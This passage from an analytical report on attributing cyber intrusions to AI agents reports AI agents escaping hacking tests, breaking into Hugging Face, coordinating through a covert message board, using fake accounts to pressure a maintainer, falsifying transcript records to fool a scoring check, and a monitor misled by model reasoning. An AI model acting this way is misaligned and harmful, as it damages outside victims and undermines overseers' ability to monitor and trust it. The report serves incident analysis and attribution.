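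The study is useful for assessing a state-level incident mainly because almost all the behaviour it recorded took place in ordinary use. It found nothing catastrophic, but it covered only what users noticed and chose to post, so it would have missed an agent that entered a government network unseen.

#### Tests at AISI

Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI catalogued belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so these were not 19 separate events. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions. It took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The other five models did so in none of their 44 runs, but by the rule of three their combined rate could still be as high as 7 percent. Because the rates differ so much, the average across all seven models,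 1 in 12 runs, is a poor estimate for any one of them.

The tests were also unusually permissive. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Some of the instructions also contained errors that ruled out the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such errors. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. But the agent that invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer had no instructions to deceive anyone, so an analyst can no longer treat deception as a sign that a human was involved.

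#### Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and no further incidents of similar severity turned up. The company also simulated one of the situations, and Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time.

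The same behaviour can therefore have a rate of 80 percent for one model facing a task with no permitted solution, 1 in 23,500 for test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or 1 in 69 million for nearly everything the company could search. An analyst who quotes any of these rates without its denominator can make the AI hypothesis look almost certain or absurd.

Meta's disclosure adds less evidence than a separate case from another company normally would. It did not include the number of test runs. According to The News, a spokesperson for Irregular, which had run the test, told Reuters that the cause was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests that one outside partner had built. Five of the known incidents may therefore come from one fault, and a rule that treats cases as independent would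 give them too much weight.

#### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy system that its owners leave open to attack so they can study the attackers. In their honeypot, Reworr and Volkov hid instructions that a language model might obey and an ordinary script would ignore. They used response times to rule out human attackers, because agents in their trials usually replied within 1.7 seconds. Eight sessions in about three months followed the hidden instructions, but at least one was so slow that the attacker was probably human. By December 2025, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public dashboard, showed 14 possible agents in 16.6 million interactions, and only three had passed both tests.

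These rates are probably too low. The denominator counts attempts, and a single internet address made 156,368 of them, so the share of attackers using agents must be higher than the share of attempts. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist hidden instructions, so this method is most likely to miss the newest agents. Reworr and Volkov add that attackers who target state-level systems may use more sophisticated methods that a public decoy won't capture. Even a perfect honeypot would count agents that people had sent along with any acting on their own.

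### Do tests without safeguards count?

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all happened during tests of hacking ability. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler compared all but Meta's and concludes that they are not evidence about ordinary commercial use, because the testers had reduced the safeguards or allowed things that customers normally can't do. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. It found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents.

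This objection is largely right about frequency. How often an agent attacks the wrong target after being told to attack something is a poor guide to how often an agent that schedules deliveries will attack anything. But attribution also has to cover agents that aren't in commercial use. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published during a test ran on 15 real systems, and their owners would have had to explain the intrusion wherever the agent came from. Incidents from tests therefore belong in the prior for an agent escaping a test. They are weak evidence only when setting the prior for the other AI row on the list, an agent exceeding its task.

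There is some evidence for that row too. The incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected come from ordinary use, though most are minor. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a stubborn problem rather than a quirk of one company's training. The shared fault at Irregular weakens this argument somewhat because it explains how the agents reached the internet, but it doesn't explain why some of them carried on after recognising that their targets were real.

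Safeguards can fail as well. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Newer models took harmful actions in about 30 percent of the simulated runs, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic thinks better training may have helped, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised a test. If they did, low rates in tests could understate the danger in ordinary use, which is the reverse of the original objection.

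### Building the prior from its parts

An analyst can also estimate how many AI incidents there should have been, without waiting for investigators to find them. This takes three figures: the number of agent runs with the ability and the access to do harm (*N*), the chance that such a run attacks an outsider without instructions (*p*), and the chance that the attack causes damage of the kind in question (*d*). If *H* is the number of comparable incidents from all other causes, then

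$$\text{prior for AI} = \frac{Npd}{Npd + H}$$

Suppose a million agent runs a year have the necessary skill and an open path to the internet. If one run in 10,000 attacks an outsider, and one in 50 of those attacks disrupts something as important as the logistics network, AI agents cause two such incidents a year. If states, criminals and malfunctions cause another 400 comparable incidents a year, the prior probability that an AI agent caused any given one is 2/402, or about 0.5 percent.

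These numbers are invented, and the result is fragile. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the expected number of AI incidents could be 27 times higher or lower, and the prior could be anywhere from 0.02 to 12 percent. Still, the method has a practical advantage over counting because analysts can argue about each estimate separately and update only the one that the news concerns.

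Ability is the part that changes fastest. For a report on February and March 2026, METR collected 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 25 of the cases involve both overreach and deception, but none of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. METR judged that keeping a rogue agent running despite a determined effort to shut it down was well beyond anything it had observed. In June, Bollinger and colleagues still thought that, to escape and gather resources, an agent would need abilities that AI systems had not fully demonstrated. Within weeks, that summer's incidents had made part of that assessment out of date. An estimate of ability that is more than a few months old should probably be treated as a minimum.

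Access depends on the case. A team can ask whether AI agents were running on the victim's network, or at a supplier with valid passwords, and whether the failed system could be reached from the internet. If the system had no outside connection and nobody had installed an agent inside, the prior should fall sharply, whatever the general rate is.

Propensity, or how readily an agent with the ability and the access will overstep, is the least certain part. In AISI's tests, the rate was 21 percent for one model under one set of conditions, with no observed cases for five others. An analyst also can't simply average propensity and multiply it by the other parts, because ability, access and propensity tend to be high in the same runs. Developers test their most capable models with the filters off, sometimes with internet access. Suppose two dangerous features each occur in 1 percent of runs. If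 they are unrelated, 1 run in 10,000 has both, but if they always occur together, 1 in 100 does.

### Asking experts, and reporting a range

Where there are no counts, these figures will usually have to come from experts. A team can ask several of them separately, before they hear the details of the incident, so that the evidence doesn't affect the prior. Asking about the parts is probably better than asking for the prior itself, because a security engineer may know how often companies leave passwords within an agent's reach but have no useful view on how often AI attacks governments.

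However, expert judgment has no record of success on this question. The six CIA analysts in the 1969 experiment were specialists too, and their starting estimates were far apart. AI specialists may overestimate the likelihood of a runaway agent because they can easily imagine one, while people who have spent 20 years tracking state hackers may barely consider it. The people with the best information on propensity also tend to work for the companies whose agents might be responsible.

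Reporting a range, with a reason for each end, is more honest than giving a single number. Public disclosures in 2026 include one incident from OpenAI, four from Anthropic, one from Meta and one from AISI, in which the attack failed. If investigators explained 7,000 serious intrusions in the same period, those seven would be 1 in 1,000. The true share could well be many times higher, because victims had missed several of the seven and agents are becoming more common. But none of the seven did damage on a national scale. A range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 seems defensible for a serious intrusion when nothing else is known about it, though the range rests on judgment as much as on the counts.

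In the logistics case, that range would give a posterior for AI of 7 to 59 percent, with a state as the leading explanation at the low end and AI at the high end. Reporting only the middle of the range would hide this. The team could instead report the prior at which AI overtakes a state as the leading explanation, about 1 in 91, so that readers who disagree about how common runaway agents are can see which explanation leads under their own estimate.

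## How the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 was attributed

Hugging Face cut the intruder off from its systems on 13 July 2026. On 21 July the public learned that the intruder was a large group of OpenAI's agents taking a test. Between those dates the two companies investigated separately, and until 20 July neither knew that the other was working on the same incident.

### What each company knew

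Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July. By then its staff had used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct the intrusion in hours, a job that would usually take days. They were confident that an agent framework had carried out the intrusion, and they thought someone had built it on a security research harness, which is software that lets a language model use tools and run commands. They didn't know which model it ran on. They wrote of an "attacker" and reported the incident to law enforcement.

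The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first refused to analyse real attack commands, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's post and asked, as a customer and possible victim, whether the intruder had reached any of its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this enquiry to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, but the technical report OpenAI released later dates it to 17 July.

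On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Investigators traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

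In the meantime, outsiders mostly assumed people were behind the agent. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, noted that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack and discussed nation-state hackers and cybercriminals who were starting to build such systems. Underhill's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* (2026), published the same day, said that "attackers" had used an AI agent to get in.

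Also on 20 July, OpenAI described a separate incident in which it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anyone who read both this story and the Hugging Face one that day had a reason to add an escaped test agent to the list of possible explanations.

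### Warnings from May onwards

OpenAI's technical report traces the behaviour back to 8 May. During training, an agent received a task that depended on online files it couldn't open, and it tried to reach the internet through the server that supplied its software packages. On 12 May another agent left a note on that server asking if anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found notes there and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and a team inside OpenAI had noticed both the message board and the forbidden access.

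On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. The next day, responders discovered that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline and fixed the vulnerabilities they had found, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Within a day agents had set up a new message board.

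OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. Still, the tools raised alerts and people investigated them, which qualifies the claim in Cybernetic Forests' essay that nobody was monitoring the run. On 27 June the responders had the cause right but misjudged how serious it was.

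### What the agents were trying to do

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and the contents of the main message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Redwood Research attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also sells. Most of the rest came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

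METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had said on 21 July that they broke in to steal solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that count as proof of success, so they already had the answers. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scoring program to check their transcripts and reject any code they hadn't earned in the intended way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

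The agents were well organised, though they sometimes got in one another's way. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number, sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some recruiters pressed agents that were nearly out of time to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time soon joined the attack. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they expected the research to be useful and were inclined to help their "peers".

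At least a fifth of the agents also showed interest in altering their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained at least one falsified record of a command. In every case METR saw, the agents reasoned about fooling the scoring program rather than people.

### Which explanations were on the lists

Hugging Face's post lists two possibilities for the unknown model, either a hosted model that the attacker had jailbroken or a downloadable one with no restrictions. Both assume that someone wanted the break-in and chose a model that would help. The post omits a third possibility, that a developer had switched off its own model's safeguards for a test. Hugging Face may have considered other possibilities without publishing them.

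OpenAI's list seems to have been even shorter. Its staff were asking whether an intruder had reached OpenAI's data, and there is no sign that anyone there asked on 17 July whether OpenAI was the intruder. Two days later they were investigating their own agents, but as a separate matter.

It was reasonable to assume that people were directing the July intrusion. There was no confirmed precedent for an agent doing this on its own, and agents on the same platform can be used for ordinary crime. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from November, in which an agent published a fake AI model containing password-stealing software. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the software ran on the machine that had made it and exposed the agent's secrets. Researchers at the software company JFrog could see that the agent ran on GPT-5.4,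 and they had its access key, which OpenAI could in principle match to a customer. Stealing passwords is a very common criminal aim, though an analyst too influenced by the July case might have called this another runaway agent.

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) would have helped a little in July. Hugging Face's published evidence ruled out a plain malfunction, but none of it counted against a state, a criminal group or an undirected AI agent. An ACH matrix would have shown those three tied, which would at least have kept the AI hypothesis under consideration if somebody had listed it.

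### Which evidence separated them

The table uses Bayes' rule to show which evidence helped distinguish an agent that nobody told to break in from an agent that people sent to do it. The prior odds are 1 to 50. The prior and all the likelihood ratios are invented, and sensible ratios are much easier to pick when the answer is known.

| Evidence | Ratio in favour of an undirected agent | Probability of an undirected agent |
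|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 2% |
| Thousands of actions at machine speed | 1 | 2% |
| A harness that looked like a security-research tool | 2 | 4% |
| Benchmark files among the stolen data | 5 | 17% |
| OpenAI's server name, the shared outside account and the matching credentials | 50 | 91% |
| The agents' instructions and transcripts | 100 | 99.9% |

Speed gets a ratio of 1 because an agent works just as fast for a criminal. Speed was still the best sign that an agent was involved at all. Willison (2026) notes that, in Hugging Face's view, a human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses, but more slowly. The attacker's skill also did little to identify the culprit. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believed that a downloadable model from 2025 with a suitable harness could have carried out this kind of intrusion in most networks. If Ptacek is right,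 the list of suspects extended far beyond the leading AI companies.

The harness deserves a ratio only slightly above 1, because intruders often use security researchers' tools. The stolen data is stronger evidence, because the agents took private files belonging to CyberGym, another test of AI hacking ability, and few criminals could use them. But a rival developer might want those files, and the agents also took source code and credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging, which any spy would want. A ratio of 5 for the stolen data may therefore be too high.

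The evidence of 20 July was much stronger, though each piece had an innocent explanation. Many of the Hugging Face credentials that the agents started with were already public, so two unrelated intruders could have picked up the same ones. OpenAI says in its own report only that the match made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident. The server name and the outside account made a coincidence very unlikely, but they showed only that the attack had passed through OpenAI's systems. A criminal group that had broken into OpenAI first could have left the same traces, which is why the table doesn't reach near-certainty until the last row.

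Some of the evidence could have misled investigators. Hugging Face wrote of separating real damage from "decoy activity", and decoys suggest an intruder who is thinking about the defenders. But hundreds of agents were at work, and some of that activity may have been failed experiments. The message board would have been confusing too. Its odd, compressed messages were very unlikely to have come from people, but an investigator who saw agents giving orders and recruiting one another might well have looked for a person in charge.

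The agents' motive would have been almost impossible to guess from outside. They broke into a company that wasn't an enemy of anyone involved, to learn about a check that apparently didn't exist.

### What a key assumptions check might have caught

Hugging Face assumed, without saying so, that somebody wanted the intrusion to happen. If its team had written that assumption down and considered alternatives, an obvious next step would have been to ask who else runs unrestricted models with security-research tools. AI developers and the firms that test for them do, and there aren't many. Hugging Face could have called each of them and given their staff the name of the outside account to search for. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found the OpenAI server name or whether anyone recognised it at first, but if someone did, a single call might have been enough.

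By 17 July, OpenAI had good reasons to doubt its premise that its test agents could not get out. One team had seen agents on the internet in May, others had linked the June scanning to a hacking test, and on 5 July responders had found the package server compromised. OpenAI's agents had also been using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials since 13 May, in work that OpenAI has not connected to the later attack. If someone had seen all this evidence together, they would probably have asked whether the agent framework in Hugging Face's post was OpenAI's own.

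However, nobody had all of this information in one place. The on-call staff of 27 June knew about the message board, but the leaders of incident response didn't, and the employees who wrote to Hugging Face may not have known either. If those employees had run a key assumptions check, they could easily have concluded that the test environment was secure, because it was designed to be. The team needed a colleague from another part of the company, since an outsider wouldn't have fixed this, or a rule that anyone running hacking tests searches their logs whenever a victim reports an intrusion by an unknown agent. Such a search would take little effort compared with the value of what it might find.

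### Did the answer depend on the developer's records?

It is mostly true that ordinary forensics identified an AI operator within days and that only the developer's records could show that nobody had directed it, but both claims need some qualification.

Hugging Face publicly attributed the intrusion to an agent three days after cutting off the agent's access, but it had better evidence than most victims get. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is the company's detailed timeline. According to a passage quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, investigators reconstructed the intrusion from the agent's own logs on an outside machine it had been using. A victim with only its own server logs might have needed much longer to identify an agent, or might have concluded only that the attacker had good scripts.

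Besides identifying an agent, Hugging Face's evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server, which pointed to the company the agents came from. The last step required OpenAI's records to show that the agents' task was a test and that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

METR's review gives outsiders a partial check on those records. OpenAI selected the transcripts that METR read, set the dates it could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. METR says it verified that the data covered the vast majority of the relevant activity, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where METR says otherwise. METR's researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They were also aware that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from inviting outside review. They say this affected some drafting and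 redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their remit did not include checking OpenAI's own technical report.

Some of the agents had also learned to edit the log, which was the best evidence of what they had done, and had falsified some of the records. The falsified commands that METR found were small and obvious tests, but METR can't rule out that it missed subtler ones.

The alternatives still look weak. Willison linked to a commentary in which Martin Alderson asked whether the affair was "a very bad marketing stunt". A stunt would have required OpenAI to invent a huge, messy archive of agents' reasoning and publish a list of its own missed warnings. A secret human instruction is harder to exclude completely, but that theory would have to account for why hundreds of agents wrote at such length about a scoring program and noted that the attack was outside their task. The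 admission also hurt OpenAI, which makes it more credible than a denial would have been.

The announcement of 21 July was right about who was responsible, but OpenAI and METR later corrected other parts of the account. OpenAI first described the main model as "pre-release" and a week later explained that it had never planned to release the model. METR revised the account of the motive. The Black Hat talk in August traced the behaviour back to May, earlier than first thought. The reasons for an act can stay uncertain for weeks after the culprit is correctly identified, even when the culprit's complete reasoning is on file.

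### How much was luck?

OpenAI said in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The technical report makes the discovery look more accidental. Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert of 19 July, and those attacks played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, which had ended six days earlier. Without those attacks, OpenAI's investigators might not have found the stored credentials that week. Hugging Face still had the server name, so the companies could have made the connection another way, but it is unclear how soon.

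Several other things helped the attribution. OpenAI kept the relevant files, followed the evidence to an outside company and disclosed the result within a day of making the connection. Hugging Face understood AI agents better than almost any other victim would, could run a large model on its own machines, and was willing to publish before it had identified a culprit. The agents were hiding from a scoring program and, as far as METR could see, made no serious attempt to mislead human investigators. Anthropic's earlier incidents, which went unnoticed for months, may be a better guide to what happens without this combination.

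### If the victim had been a defence ministry

OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face because Hugging Face had published an account of the attack. A defence ministry would probably have classified the evidence, and a developer that doesn't know about an intrusion has no reason to compare it with its own logs. Investigators would then have to approach developers themselves and decide how much they could reveal.

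Some of those developers might be abroad or work for a rival's armed forces. They could refuse to answer, or they might not have kept any records. Even a confession could be a cover story. The Hugging Face case suggests one partial test. OpenAI could name credentials that Hugging Face knew the intruder had taken, and a ministry could hold back a few details and see whether the developer's logs contain them. A match would show that the records concern the right incident, but not that they are complete or that nobody had removed the original order from them.

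Several countries would also have an obvious motive to attack a defence ministry, whereas investigators at Hugging Face had no strong reason to suspect any particular country. The benchmark files that served as a clue would probably be missing too, because a defence network is unlikely to hold any.

The route of an attack could also mislead investigators about its origin. The agents worked through an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone on the internet. They seem to have used it because it was available. If the application had belonged to a firm in a hostile country, the traffic would have appeared to come from that country, even if no agent had tried to frame anyone.

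The ministry's analysts might be slower, too. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to reconstruct the intrusion quickly after the commercial ones refused, and Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. A government team would need a capable model, approved in advance, that it could run on its own machines. Without one, the team could spend the first days of a crisis reading logs by hand while officials who already have a suspect in mind wait for an answer.

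## Stating probability and confidence

Officials who have to respond to an incident usually see a few sentences from the investigators without the calculation behind them, and those sentences can easily mislead. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds than the 65 to 35 Kent had in mind. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

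### Two official scales

US and British intelligence now attach percentages to their probability words. The table compares the scale in ODNI's Directive 203 with the yardstick in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| Directive 203 | Range | UK yardstick | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
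| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

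The American bands share endpoints, so 20 percent is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, so an analyst who arrives at 7 percent has to round up or down.

Both scales handle very low probabilities poorly, and the AI hypothesis often has a very low probability. Directive 203 has no term for anything below 1 percent. The British term "remote chance" covers both one in a million and one in 20, although a government might ignore the first and prepare for the second.

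Neither scale seems to have changed in 2025 or 2026. The U.S. Intelligence Community's website dates the directive's latest revision to June 2023, and the British government lists no update to its guidance since March 2025. ODNI's *Transparency*, a list of the office's recent actions, lists new guidance on keeping analysis rigorous when agencies use AI to produce it, but no change to the probability words.

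### Confidence is a separate rating

Analytic confidence is a rating of how well founded a judgment is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about two tennis players might also give each a 50 percent chance of winning, but with low confidence, because news of an injury could change the figure greatly.

Under Directive 203, confidence can depend on the logic of the argument, the quantity and quality of the sources, and how well analysts understand the topic. The directive doesn't define low, moderate and high, so agencies supply their own definitions. The public version of the January 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US election gives typical ones. High confidence generally means good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means credible and plausible information without enough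 corroboration, and low confidence means the information is fragmentary or its sources are questionable.

British analysts use the same three ratings, based on the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They add a statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where possible, how to reduce it.

Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence because the combination can be ambiguous. "We have low confidence that an attack is likely" could mean that thin evidence points to an attack, or that an attack probably isn't coming.

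### The logistics case in words

The failure at the logistics network shows how much the wording can depend on the prior. Bayes' rule gave these posteriors for AI:

| Prior for AI | Posterior | Directive 203 | UK yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | Below the lowest band | Remote chance |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.6% | Very unlikely | Between remote chance and highly unlikely |
| 1 in 100 | 42% | Unlikely | Realistic possibility |
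| 1 in 20 | 79% | Likely | Between likely and highly likely |

In the third row, the posterior is 46 percent for a state, which Directive 203 calls a "roughly even chance", and 42 percent for AI, which it calls "unlikely". An official who saw only those words would think the evidence clearly pointed to a state, although the two probabilities are only four points apart. The British yardstick calls both a "realistic possibility".

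The evidence is the same in every row. If the prior could lie anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20, the team has no sound basis for choosing one row over another, so its confidence should be low even if its best estimate is in the first row. An engineer with records of thousands of disk failures could give a probability of 0.7 percent with high confidence. The logistics team could give the same figure for AI only with low confidence, because a better-founded prior might change "remote" to "likely" without any new facts about the incident.

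The team still has to choose a number when its confidence is low. In spring 2011, US officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Their estimates ran from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent, and President Obama found the discussion confusing. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues that a range of probabilities can always be condensed into a single, clearer estimate.

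In the logistics case, the team has to condense the priors first. Suppose it thinks 1 in 10,000 is probably right but sees a 10 percent chance that 1 in 20 is. Its prior is then

$$0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.00509$$

or about 1 in 200, and the posterior for AI is 27 percent. The small chance of a high prior contributes nearly all of that. For the posterior to stay at 5 percent or below, the team could give the higher prior a chance of little more than 1 percent. A team that writes "remote" and then adds "low confidence" should therefore check whether some of its doubt belongs in the probability.

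### Havana syndrome and a weapon nobody had seen

In late 2016, US officials in Havana began to report strange sensations and painful symptoms. Hundreds of similar reports followed from other places, and intelligence agencies had to judge whether a foreign adversary was attacking Americans with an unknown device. They published the probability and confidence ratings behind their answers, though without naming the agencies. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) and the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) record the positions of seven agencies:

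| Agencies | March 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Very unlikely that an adversary was responsible. Confidence moderate (three) or moderate to high (two). | The same |
| One | Unlikely. Low confidence. | Roughly even chance that a foreign actor used a novel weapon on a small number of people. Low confidence. |
| One | Unlikely. Low confidence. | Roughly even chance that such a weapon exists, but unlikely that anyone used it in these events. Low confidence. |

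In 2023 the two dissenting agencies had reviewed the same evidence as the others, but one of them found it less compelling because US intelligence had failed to detect some adversaries' activities. It disagreed with the others about how likely an attack was to leave a trace that investigators could find. If that chance is nine in ten, finding no trace cuts the odds of an attack to a tenth of what they were. If it is one in two, finding no trace only halves the odds. An agency with less faith in the search should therefore assign a higher probability to an attack, as this one did.

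The 2023 assessment gives the two agencies' judgment of "unlikely" and their low confidence in the same sentence, which breaks the rule against combining likelihood and confidence. The 2025 summary is easier to follow because it puts them in separate sentences.

The agencies also had to assess a mechanism with no confirmed precedent. In 2023 five of them judged it very unlikely that any deliberate mechanism had caused the symptoms. The other two said "unlikely", because they considered radiofrequency energy a plausible cause. In 2025 the five conceded they couldn't rule out a foreign role in a few cases. But they thought a foreign actor would most likely have used something based on well-established science, such as an acoustic device or a nonlethal chemical, rather than a novel weapon. In effect, they gave a novel weapon a lower prior than established technology, without setting it to zero.

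The other two agencies changed their minds after reading about progress in foreign weapons research. One judged it "likely" that a foreign actor had a radiofrequency weapon. Apparently the same agency saw a roughly even chance that someone had used a novel weapon on Americans. "Likely" means at most 80 percent, and a "roughly even chance" means at least 45 percent. If both judgments concern the same weapon, the agency must have thought that, if a foreign actor had it, there was at least a 56 percent chance that the actor had used it on these people (0.45/0.80). Yet all the agencies agreed that years of work had produced no compelling intelligence tying a foreign actor to any particular event. The public summary doesn't explain how the agency got from the weapon's existence to its use. The seventh agency kept the two questions separate. An attribution team could do the same by giving one probability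 that an AI agent was able to cause an incident and another that one did.

Both assessments include ways they could be wrong. Analysts who had never worked on the subject helped identify four for the 2025 assessment, including a scientific breakthrough and an undetected covert operation. The 2023 assessment lists findings that would reopen the question, such as the discovery that an adversary had a specific device in the field at the right time.

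Crawford (2024), the chairman of a House intelligence subcommittee, alleged in *Investigating the Intelligence Community's Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents* that the 2023 assessment lacked analytic integrity. On 11 June 2026 a deputy director of national intelligence signed a memo revoking two assessments, according to 14ymedio's *Revoked* (2026). According to the memo, as reported by KEYT, the assessments left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and held to a position that "relied on absence of evidence".

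That last criticism would be fair wherever nobody had looked properly, but it is weaker for the key incidents in which, according to the 2023 assessment, investigators had comprehensive information about the location and still found no sign of an adversary. Revoking an assessment also doesn't make the opposite conclusion more probable. The following month, the Pentagon renamed its investigating team the Directed Energy Bio-Effects Cross-Functional Team, as *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026) notes. The new name includes one of the disputed explanations, so people who see it may think that explanation is settled.

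### COVID-19 and evidence that fits both explanations

The origin of COVID-19 is closer to the logistics case in one respect, because the evidence did little to distinguish between the explanations. The U.S. Intelligence Community's 2021 *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* considers two explanations, natural exposure to an infected animal and an accident connected with laboratory research. In a two-day ACH exercise, analysts from across the agencies found that most reporting was consistent with both, and they judged that the inconsistent reporting was not credible.

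Evidence like this hardly moves the prior odds, so the agencies' conclusions should mostly reflect what they thought before the exercise. The arguments in the assessment fit that pattern, with the two groups of analysts using different reference classes. Those who favoured a natural origin pointed out that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had come from animals, and that hunters, farmers and merchants with regular animal contact greatly outnumber laboratory workers. Those who favoured a laboratory accident started from a narrower set of facts: the Wuhan Institute of Virology did risky work on coronaviruses, sometimes with inadequate precautions, and the first known clusters were in Wuhan.

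Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin with low confidence, and one agency favoured a laboratory accident with moderate confidence. Analysts at three others couldn't agree. The lone agency's higher confidence needs explaining, because it had much the same inconclusive reporting as the rest, but it is no reason to think that agency was right.

By June 2023 the Department of Energy and the FBI both favoured a laboratory accident, but for different reasons, according to ODNI (2023). The CIA was undecided then, but in January 2025 it favoured a laboratory origin with low confidence. *The CIA believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (Klepper, 2025) reports that the change was not based on new intelligence. A memo obtained by a campaign group and described in U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent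 COVID origins study* says the CIA had decided "to more precisely define its position". The group adds that two unnamed agencies changed their confidence levels because of new reporting. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured a natural origin.

An agency may reasonably change its view after reweighing old evidence. But readers can't tell whether new evidence prompted the change unless the agency explains it, and Directive 203 requires analysts to do so.

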